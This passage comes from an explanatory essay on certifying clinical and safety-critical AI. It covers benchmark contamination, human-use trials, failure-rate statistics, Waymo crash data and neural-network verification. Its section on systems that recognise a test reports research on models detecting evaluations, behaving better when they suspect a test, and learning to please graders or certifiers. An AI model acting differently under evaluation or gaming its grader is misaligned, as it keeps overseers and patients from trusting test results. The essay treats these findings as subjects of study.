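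Most benchmarks have much less support than that. *Measuring What Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty, so with the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to luck.

Another problem is that a language model's training text may include the examination and its answers. To look for signs of this, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024), hid one of the wrong options in questions from MMLU, a popular test of academic and professional knowledge, and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly 57% of the time. This suggests it had seen some of the questions before, since knowing a subject is little help in guessing the exact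 wording of a wrong answer.

Memorised questions do not always explain a high score. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

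A certifier can do the same by writing new patient files and keeping them secret. If the system runs on the company's servers, the company can record every question, so the files will not stay secret for long. The certifier should plan to replace the files after a few uses.

An examination also becomes less useful when nearly every candidate does well, which researchers call saturation. This can happen quickly. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022 and its Med-Gemini scored 91.1% in April 2024. Clinicians who checked the questions for the Med-Gemini team judged 7.4% of them unfit for use because of missing information, a wrong answer in the key, or ambiguity. A model that scores 98% on such a test may have learned some of the errors in the key.

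Altering exam questions can reveal whether a model relied on familiar patterns. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 38. The researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might also have done worse on them. Still, the large difference between the two models suggests that added difficulty alone does not explain the drops.

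*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft, instead removed information from the test questions. GPT-5 correctly answered about 81% of a set of questions about medical images, and about 68% without the images. Much of its score therefore did not depend on its ability to read the images, which is the ability a hospital would want to know about.

Details that should not matter can also change a recommendation. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its recommendation if the text mentioned that friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. A certifier who used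 only one version of each case would have missed this effect. Certifiers should test the prescription system in the same way, with files in which a husband writes that his wife's tremor is "nothing new".

### When people use the system

All these tests put questions directly to a model. A patient has to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, and either step can go wrong.

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean and other researchers, mostly at Oxford, measured how much performance is lost when members of the public use the models. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. The participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual methods,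 such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | About the same as people using a model |

The models did well alone, but people who used them were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who did not. Some users left out important symptoms. The researchers read the opening messages of 30 conversations, and 16 gave only part of the necessary information. Users also ignored good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, but users included one in their final answers far less often.

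Small differences in wording sometimes had serious effects. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients got better results than real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. This matters because simulated patients are cheap, and a company would like to use thousands of them in place of a trial.

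The participants were acting out a scenario, and somebody with a real headache may describe it more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the 34.5% is not an estimate of how people would do with a model from 2026. Finding that out would require running the trial again with the newer model. A better benchmark score would not be enough, since the 2024 models already did very well at naming conditions when they worked alone.

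Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. The benefit depends on the task as well as the model, and a certifier cannot assume that a doctor who checks the system's work will combine the strengths of both.

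Trials with actors fall between benchmarks and real use. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes a trial similar to the Canadian clinical skills test. Google's AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations, and 20 primary care doctors held text conversations with actors across 149 scenarios. The actors did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher than the primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures.

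The comparison favoured AMIE in two ways. Doctors rarely diagnose strangers by text message. Many of the actors were also medical students, trainee doctors or nurse practitioners with experience of such examinations, so they may have answered questions much more clearly than members of the public would. The trial left out children and psychiatry, so it could not show whether AMIE would handle a patient taking lithium safely.

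*A Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study of a Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a later trial with real patients, in which 100 adults talked to AMIE by text before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Clinicians who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

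This trial is better evidence about actual care than any MedQA score, but it was small and had no comparison group. Even if supervisors would have to stop 3% of conversations in the long run, there would be about a 5% chance that they stopped none of the first 100.

In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied a larger supervised system across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Software based on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians made every decision. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research.

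At first, clinicians often ended a visit with a serious warning still on the screen. This became much less common after the clinics appointed people to encourage colleagues to use the software and showed clinicians how they were doing. The model did not change, so the training and encouragement were part of what made the system work. A certificate based on the Nairobi results would have to cover that support as well as the model.

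### Systems that recognise a test

Examiners can usually assume that a candidate who handles a case well in an examination could do the same at work. This assumption is weaker for an AI system that distinguishes examinations from real work and acts differently in each.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, the human comparison group 92%, and guessing 50%.

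A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. Anthropic examined whether recognition affects behaviour and published the results in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved more often in some of them. Its good results therefore seem to have depended partly on recognising the tests, though it often behaved well even with the features suppressed.

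A system may also have learned to please whoever grades it. During reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader and the user usually want the same thing, so it is hard to tell which of them the model has learned to satisfy. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

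That run included no safety training, so a finished product may behave differently. But a certifier is also a grader, and a company has a strong incentive to train its system for the certifier's examination. If graders give high marks for cautious, sympathetic explanations, the prescription system might raise its score by learning to write them for every patient, without getting any better at noticing failing kidneys.

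One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. With the clinic's agreement, a certifier could take real requests, change one detail in each, such as the date of a blood test, and mix them into a week's traffic during a shadow deployment. Invented patients are easier to recognize as tests because their histories tend to be tidy and contain exactly one problem. If the system handles the altered requests worse than similar ones in the official examination, its examination score is too high.

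The certifier can also keep the marking scheme from the company. It can give more weight to factual results, such as whether a patient had a recent blood test, than to results that depend on the grader's taste, such as whether the system's message was empathetic.

### Should AI have to pass the doctors' examination?

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in JAMA in 2026 that clinical AI should need a licence and should have to score at or above the human median on the US medical licensing examination. The FDA cites their proposal in its discussion paper, according to Innolitics. Eric Bressman, a physician who has also written about licensing AI, disagrees with the examination requirement, saying such examinations are no longer a meaningful benchmark.

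The case for a threshold is that patients should not have to rely on a system that knows less medicine than an ordinary doctor. The examination already exists, people understand what passing means, and giving it to a machine would cost very little. It could still screen out a small, cheap model, or a good one that lost some of its medical knowledge when a company trained it for something else.

Bressman is right about the leading models, though. If they all clear the threshold easily, a regulator cannot use it to choose between them or to tell whether any of them is safe. The median is also a much lower standard than it sounds, since half of all doctors score above it.

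The American examination also does not test conversation with patients, which is the part of the job that went wrong in Bean's trial. Since 2021 it has not included a test with actors playing patients, so a system could pass without ever drawing out a symptom that a patient forgot to mention. In the Canadian study, scores for communication with actors were among the few that predicted complaints.

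A system can also score highly despite a dangerous gap in its knowledge. One part of the American examination has up to 318 questions. If three of them were about lithium, a system could get all three wrong and still score 99%.

It would make sense to keep the threshold only as a reason to reject a system. A system that scores below the median should not be prescribing, but a score above it is little evidence that the system can renew prescriptions safely. A certifier needs a separate examination on renewals, with its own pass mark for mistakes that could kill someone. The questions should draw on errors that the system and its competitors have made in shadow deployments, and the certifier would have to rewrite the questions as those errors changed.

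## Estimating failure rates from tests and use

Certification requires a numerical limit on dangerous mistakes. If a regulator allows the prescription system one harmful renewal in 10,000 requests, the certifier has to work out how many correct decisions would show that the system meets that limit.

### How many tests without a failure

The earlier example, in which 3,000 good results suggested a failure rate below one in 1,000, follows a general rule. If the failure probability is p, n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier wants a system that only just breaks the limit to have at most a 5% chance of getting through by luck, so (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

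n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. For a limit of one in 10,000, the full formula gives 29,956 tests. For one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures on airliners, it gives about 3 billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, but it does not mean a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose companies submit 100 systems, of which ten practically never fail and 90 have failure rates just over the limit. The ten good ones pass, and so do four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the systems that pass are over the limit.

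The rule can also reject good systems. A system ten times safer than required still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests. If the certifier decides beforehand to allow one failure, the number of tests rises to about 47,400, and the chance of rejecting that system falls to about 8%. Forgiving a failure afterwards instead would raise the chance of passing a system that fails too often above 5%. Allowing retries also raises that chance. A company whose system is just over the permitted failure rate has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if its fixes between attempts achieve nothing.

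### What has to be true of the tests

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, the system stays the same, and the test requests cover the same conditions as real use, in the same proportions.

Thirty thousand requests from 300 patients would not be independent, because a system that misreads one patient's record will probably misread it a hundred times. An update restarts the count unless the company can show that it changed nothing important. Results from one clinic also may not apply to another. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the next.

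Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of the harmful renewals, they need twice as many tests to support the same claim. Reviewing 29,956 files at five minutes each would also take a doctor about 2,500 hours.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini defend requiring a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and an aircraft has many systems that could fail.

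Their objection is that nobody can show by testing that software meets such a limit. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A single copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

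Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability to about 0.0008 per input. By extrapolation, the program would be good enough after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

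The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so fixing later ones improves reliability less. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a bug may also introduce a worse one, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that the fix had not done so.

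Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run without failure. Under their model, if it has run for T hours, the chance that it runs another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of lasting another billion.

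Building two versions of the program does not solve the problem, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly, and both versions are more likely to fail on those. If each version fails once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Suppose instead that each fails only on the hardest 1% of inputs, and independently on one in 100 of those. Each still fails once in 10,000 overall, but they fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions were more reliable than a single one, but by much less than independence would imply.

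Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and testers could try ten a second, they could expect to see a one-in-a-billion failure within about 16 months. The prescription system is closer to this than to a flight computer, since a company can replay a year's requests overnight. The company would still need millions of different patient records and someone to judge the system's decisions.

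In a second paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back over 20 years and found their message still valid. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the simulator and the program that checks the results then became the main sources of doubt. Requirements had also become stricter by then. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, because that limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

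IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that the highest levels of reliability are very hard to show this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Aviation standards rely on documented good practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from something other than the software. Similarly, a prescription service could have a pharmacist check every lithium renewal, which would allow a less strict limit on the AI system's own failure rate.

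### Starting with a belief

Certifiers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know, for example, that a company has run millions of simulations, or that a simple backup program can stop the car. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this knowledge as a probability before the test, then update that probability with the results.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the formula above a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Suppose instead that an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues then assume the worst case that fits this belief, a 10% chance that the car is only slightly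 worse than a human driver.

The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is the safe kind. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely if the car is the safe kind, and 69 million such miles are enough to raise the odds by that factor. An assessor who was only 10% sure would start at 1 to 9, and the test would have to multiply the odds by 171. That would take 476 million miles without a death, far more than the ordinary formula requires.

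So the saving comes entirely from the prior belief, and a company has a strong incentive to recommend an optimistic one. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how many of the earlier systems that looked this good before road testing turned out to be that good. Hardly anyone has kept such records for AI systems. A short history also supports little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has worked in all five of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is six in seven.

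The method can also require more miles than the usual statistics. If the cars had killed 43 people, an assessor who began 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to conclude that they were 20% safer than human drivers. A common Bayesian analysis that starts with no strong opinion would need 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues' assessor could never conclude that the car was safer than the hundredfold goal, however many good miles it drove, because nothing in the prior belief supports a stronger claim.

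### Choosing harder tests

Another way to reduce testing is to concentrate on difficult cases. Such stress tests are good at finding faults, but passing them gives little evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes doesn't need to be tested with 20, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software works like this, because it usually fails on odd combinations of events rather than under too much of any one thing. The prescription system might cope with a patient on 12 medicines and fail on a patient with one, because a clinic wrote the date in an unusual format.

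Importance sampling turns the results of harder tests into a failure rate. Testers include more dangerous cases than occur in normal use, then give each one less weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of requests come from patients with poor kidneys, and the system makes a harmful renewal for one in 100 of those patients and for nobody else. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one failure, and quite possibly none. If the certifier instead tests the system on 5,000 requests from patients with poor kidneys, about 50 renewals will be harmful. Multiplying that 1% failure rate by these patients' 1% share of requests estimates the overall rate to within about 30%. Random sampling would need about 500,000 requests to be as precise.

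But the certifier has to know which patients are at risk. The 5,000 tests provide no evidence about the other 99%. If the certifier also tested 5,000 of them and found no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as six in 10,000. The weights also have to match the patients each clinic sees. If a clinic's patients are older and 3% of its requests, rather than 1%, come from people with poor kidneys, it will see three times as many harmful renewals as the certifier estimated.

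Durand and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches a simulation for the most likely ways for a system to fail. It has worked for systems that make a series of decisions, such as those that help aircraft avoid collisions. Nobody had extended it to models that judge single images, so Durand's team used a different method for their runway detector.

### The runway detector

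The detector finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land, and it may fail once in 10,000 approaches. Durand and colleagues estimated its failure probability with an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation, which tests the detector in simulated conditions and fits a simple statistical model of where it fails. The algorithm uses that model to choose which conditions to simulate next, usually those where a result would be most informative. Finally, it estimates how often real approaches would meet the conditions in which the detector fails.

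To keep the example clear, they varied only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and stopped the analysis after 33 rounds. The analysis gave a failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, which is 58 times the limit.

The company could fix this by shrinking the operating domain. Most of the failures happened far from the runway, and Durand and colleagues say the detector would meet the limit if it were switched on only within two nautical miles. The aircraft would have to rely on its other guidance before that point. The company could also retrain the detector, but then the certification team should describe the failures to the developers only in general terms, to keep the test cases out of the training data.

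The estimate depends heavily on the simulator and on the statistical model that fills in the untested conditions. The analysis also samples single moments, but the limit applies to whole approaches, each of which passes through many distances. Whether a few missed images spoil a landing depends on the software that tracks the runway from one image to the next.

Real flights can check the simulation, but the final test set used by Durand and colleagues had only 3,488 real images from nine flights. If all the images were independent and the detector got every one right, the failure probability per image could still be as high as about one in 1,160, at 95% confidence. But images from one flight show much the same runway and weather, so it is safer to count the nine flights as nine independent approaches. If none failed, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 28% per approach. A detector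 that missed the runway on one landing in four would have about an 8% chance of passing such a test.

Real flights could still provide enough data to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Xwing, the company behind the detector, had a cargo airline that made more than 400 flights a week. If every aircraft had carried the camera, with the detector running but controlling nothing, the airline would have collected the 29,956 approaches needed in about 75 weeks. Xwing would have had to leave the detector unchanged throughout, and somebody would have had to check the results. The same airline would need about 144,000 years to support a claim of one failure in a billion approaches.

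### Driverless cars

Driverless cars now provide the largest public record of an AI system doing a dangerous job that normally requires a licence. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated in advance how large such a record would have to be.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
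| No worse than people, if none happens in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires far more driving because deaths are rare, and estimating their rate to within 20% takes about 96 of them. The distance in the third row gives an 80% chance of showing that a car is 20% better, if it really is. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety by test driving before release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

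Companies have also reported how often a safety driver had to take over. Zhao and colleagues think that extrapolating the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but not for claims about safety. A car could need fewer takeovers over time and still make a rare fatal mistake.

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whether or not its car was at fault. Readers can calculate the approximate numbers of crashes from the published differences and percentages.

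| Outcome | Waymo | Average drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,025 | 82% |
| An airbag opened | 78 | 435 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo had only about three serious-injury crashes, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. That range accounts only for chance, so the result still depends on whether the comparison is fair.

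Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, which leaves out motorways. The human rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether Waymo's taxis make a city safer, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver in a new car would want a different one. People also fail to report many crashes, though serious injuries are more likely to be reported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of all crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, so any comparison of minor crashes depends on how the researchers correct for this.

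Waymo has an interest in the result, though Quartz (2026) reports that the company's research, some of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This 68% reduction is smaller than those Waymo reports, but it covers a different set of crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, a bias would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

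Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the overall figure. Only about 8% of Waymo's miles come from Austin, while Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area supply 89%, so a poor result in Austin would hardly move the total. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The record is therefore good evidence about those roads, but weak evidence about places where Waymo has never driven, such as a snowy town.

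The miles also come from more than one version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version or a new city would need after 69 million fatality-free miles with the old one. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, another 19 million fatality-free miles are enough. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

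Deaths are still too rare to judge separately, and Waymo's table combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million required in Kalra and Paddock's first row, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, where traffic is slower.

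Showing that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers may take fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion, because large differences are easier to detect than small ones. If the cars' death rate really is 80% below that benchmark, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in about a year and a half.

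Extra miles help much less in estimating the risk of accidents that would involve many cars at once. A cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock mention, or a faulty software update could cause such an accident. Because the cars share software, the evidence about these events amounts to a few years of one company's operations, however many miles the cars have driven.

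## Mathematical proof and run-time monitors

Some failures are too rare to count, however many miles a fleet drives. Formal verification doesn't require waiting for them to happen, because it proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set. That set can be infinite and can include inputs that would turn up once in a billion hours. But the proof covers only that set and that property, so a certifier has to check whether they match what patients or passengers need.

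### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It computes

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Each of the two terms is a ReLU, a common kind of unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a certifier wants to be sure that the output always stays below 1.5. A million random tests would all pass, but they would not prove that it always does.

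The simplest way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that the output stays below 1.5, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two units can never both be positive.

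Splitting the problem into cases recovers that fact. If a ≥ b, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives a − b, which is at most 1. If b ≥ a, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1.

Programs that do this automatically use branch-and-bound. The program calculates a bound on the output for the whole set of inputs. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the program splits the set, bounds each part, discards the parts where it has proved the property, and splits the rest again. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds an input that breaks the property, or when time runs out. If the certifier had asked for an output below 0.9, the program could have returned the counterexample a = 1, b = 0, where the output is 1.

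Every unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers need bounds that make most of the splitting unnecessary. Sloping lines work better than fixed limits. For any x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives an upper bound of (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2, which equals 1 because a and b cancel out. This proves the property without any splitting.

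### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early proofs about a realistic system in *Reluplex* (2017). They studied 45 networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

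Verifiers are now much faster. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with less than two minutes allowed for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A tool that only ran the networks and searched for bad outputs found 42 of the 47 failures, so formal methods mainly added the 139 proofs.

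The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule for stated positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
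| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the picture | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Label survives small changes to the picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |

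The overall 94% depends heavily on which problems the organisers include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists only 16 main problem sets, compared with 24 in 2026, so the change in the totals between the two years does not measure progress.

In 2023, Durand and colleagues dismissed formal verifiers as slow and unable to handle networks as large as aircraft need. The VGG16 result shows that size alone no longer rules out a proof. The kind of network also matters. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet the winner left more than a third of the problems on them unsettled. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to bound because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. The people who set the problems had also removed the easy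 ones.

Proving any of the image properties in the table does not show that the label is correct. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a proof that a label is stable does not improve that accuracy.

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 83.5% of pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 66.0% of them correctly under every such change. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital might reasonably prefer a more accurate network that is harder to verify if nobody is likely to tamper with its scans.

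Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but a false proof couldn't be detected on those problems because their makers had filtered out pictures with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten bad answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, and certifiers should want this too.

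Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed. An output proven to stay just inside a limit might therefore cross it on a clinic's computer. A certifier can allow for this by requiring some margin.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method needs no access to a network's internals and works on networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change a label that wins by a wide margin.

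If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the label is safe against any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25, a label that comes up 99% of the time is safe up to a distance of 0.58, and one that comes up 60% of the time is safe only up to 0.06.

The formula is exact, but nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a one-in-1,000 chance that any given certificate was wrong. Their classifier was right and certifiably stable up to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A distance of 0.5 is enough to change one colour value by half its full range, or all 150,528 values in a typical picture by about a third of one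 brightness step each.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that ran the original network once per scan to save time would lose it. Durand and colleagues object more broadly to methods based on pixel noise. Such noise can represent a faulty sensor, but small independent changes to pixels do not capture how a runway in low sun differs from the same runway at noon.

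### Language models

Proof is harder for text than for pictures because the set of possible inputs is so large and has so little structure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model might have to try them all. Proof becomes feasible when the inputs follow a pattern that a program can analyze, such as a form with fixed fields.

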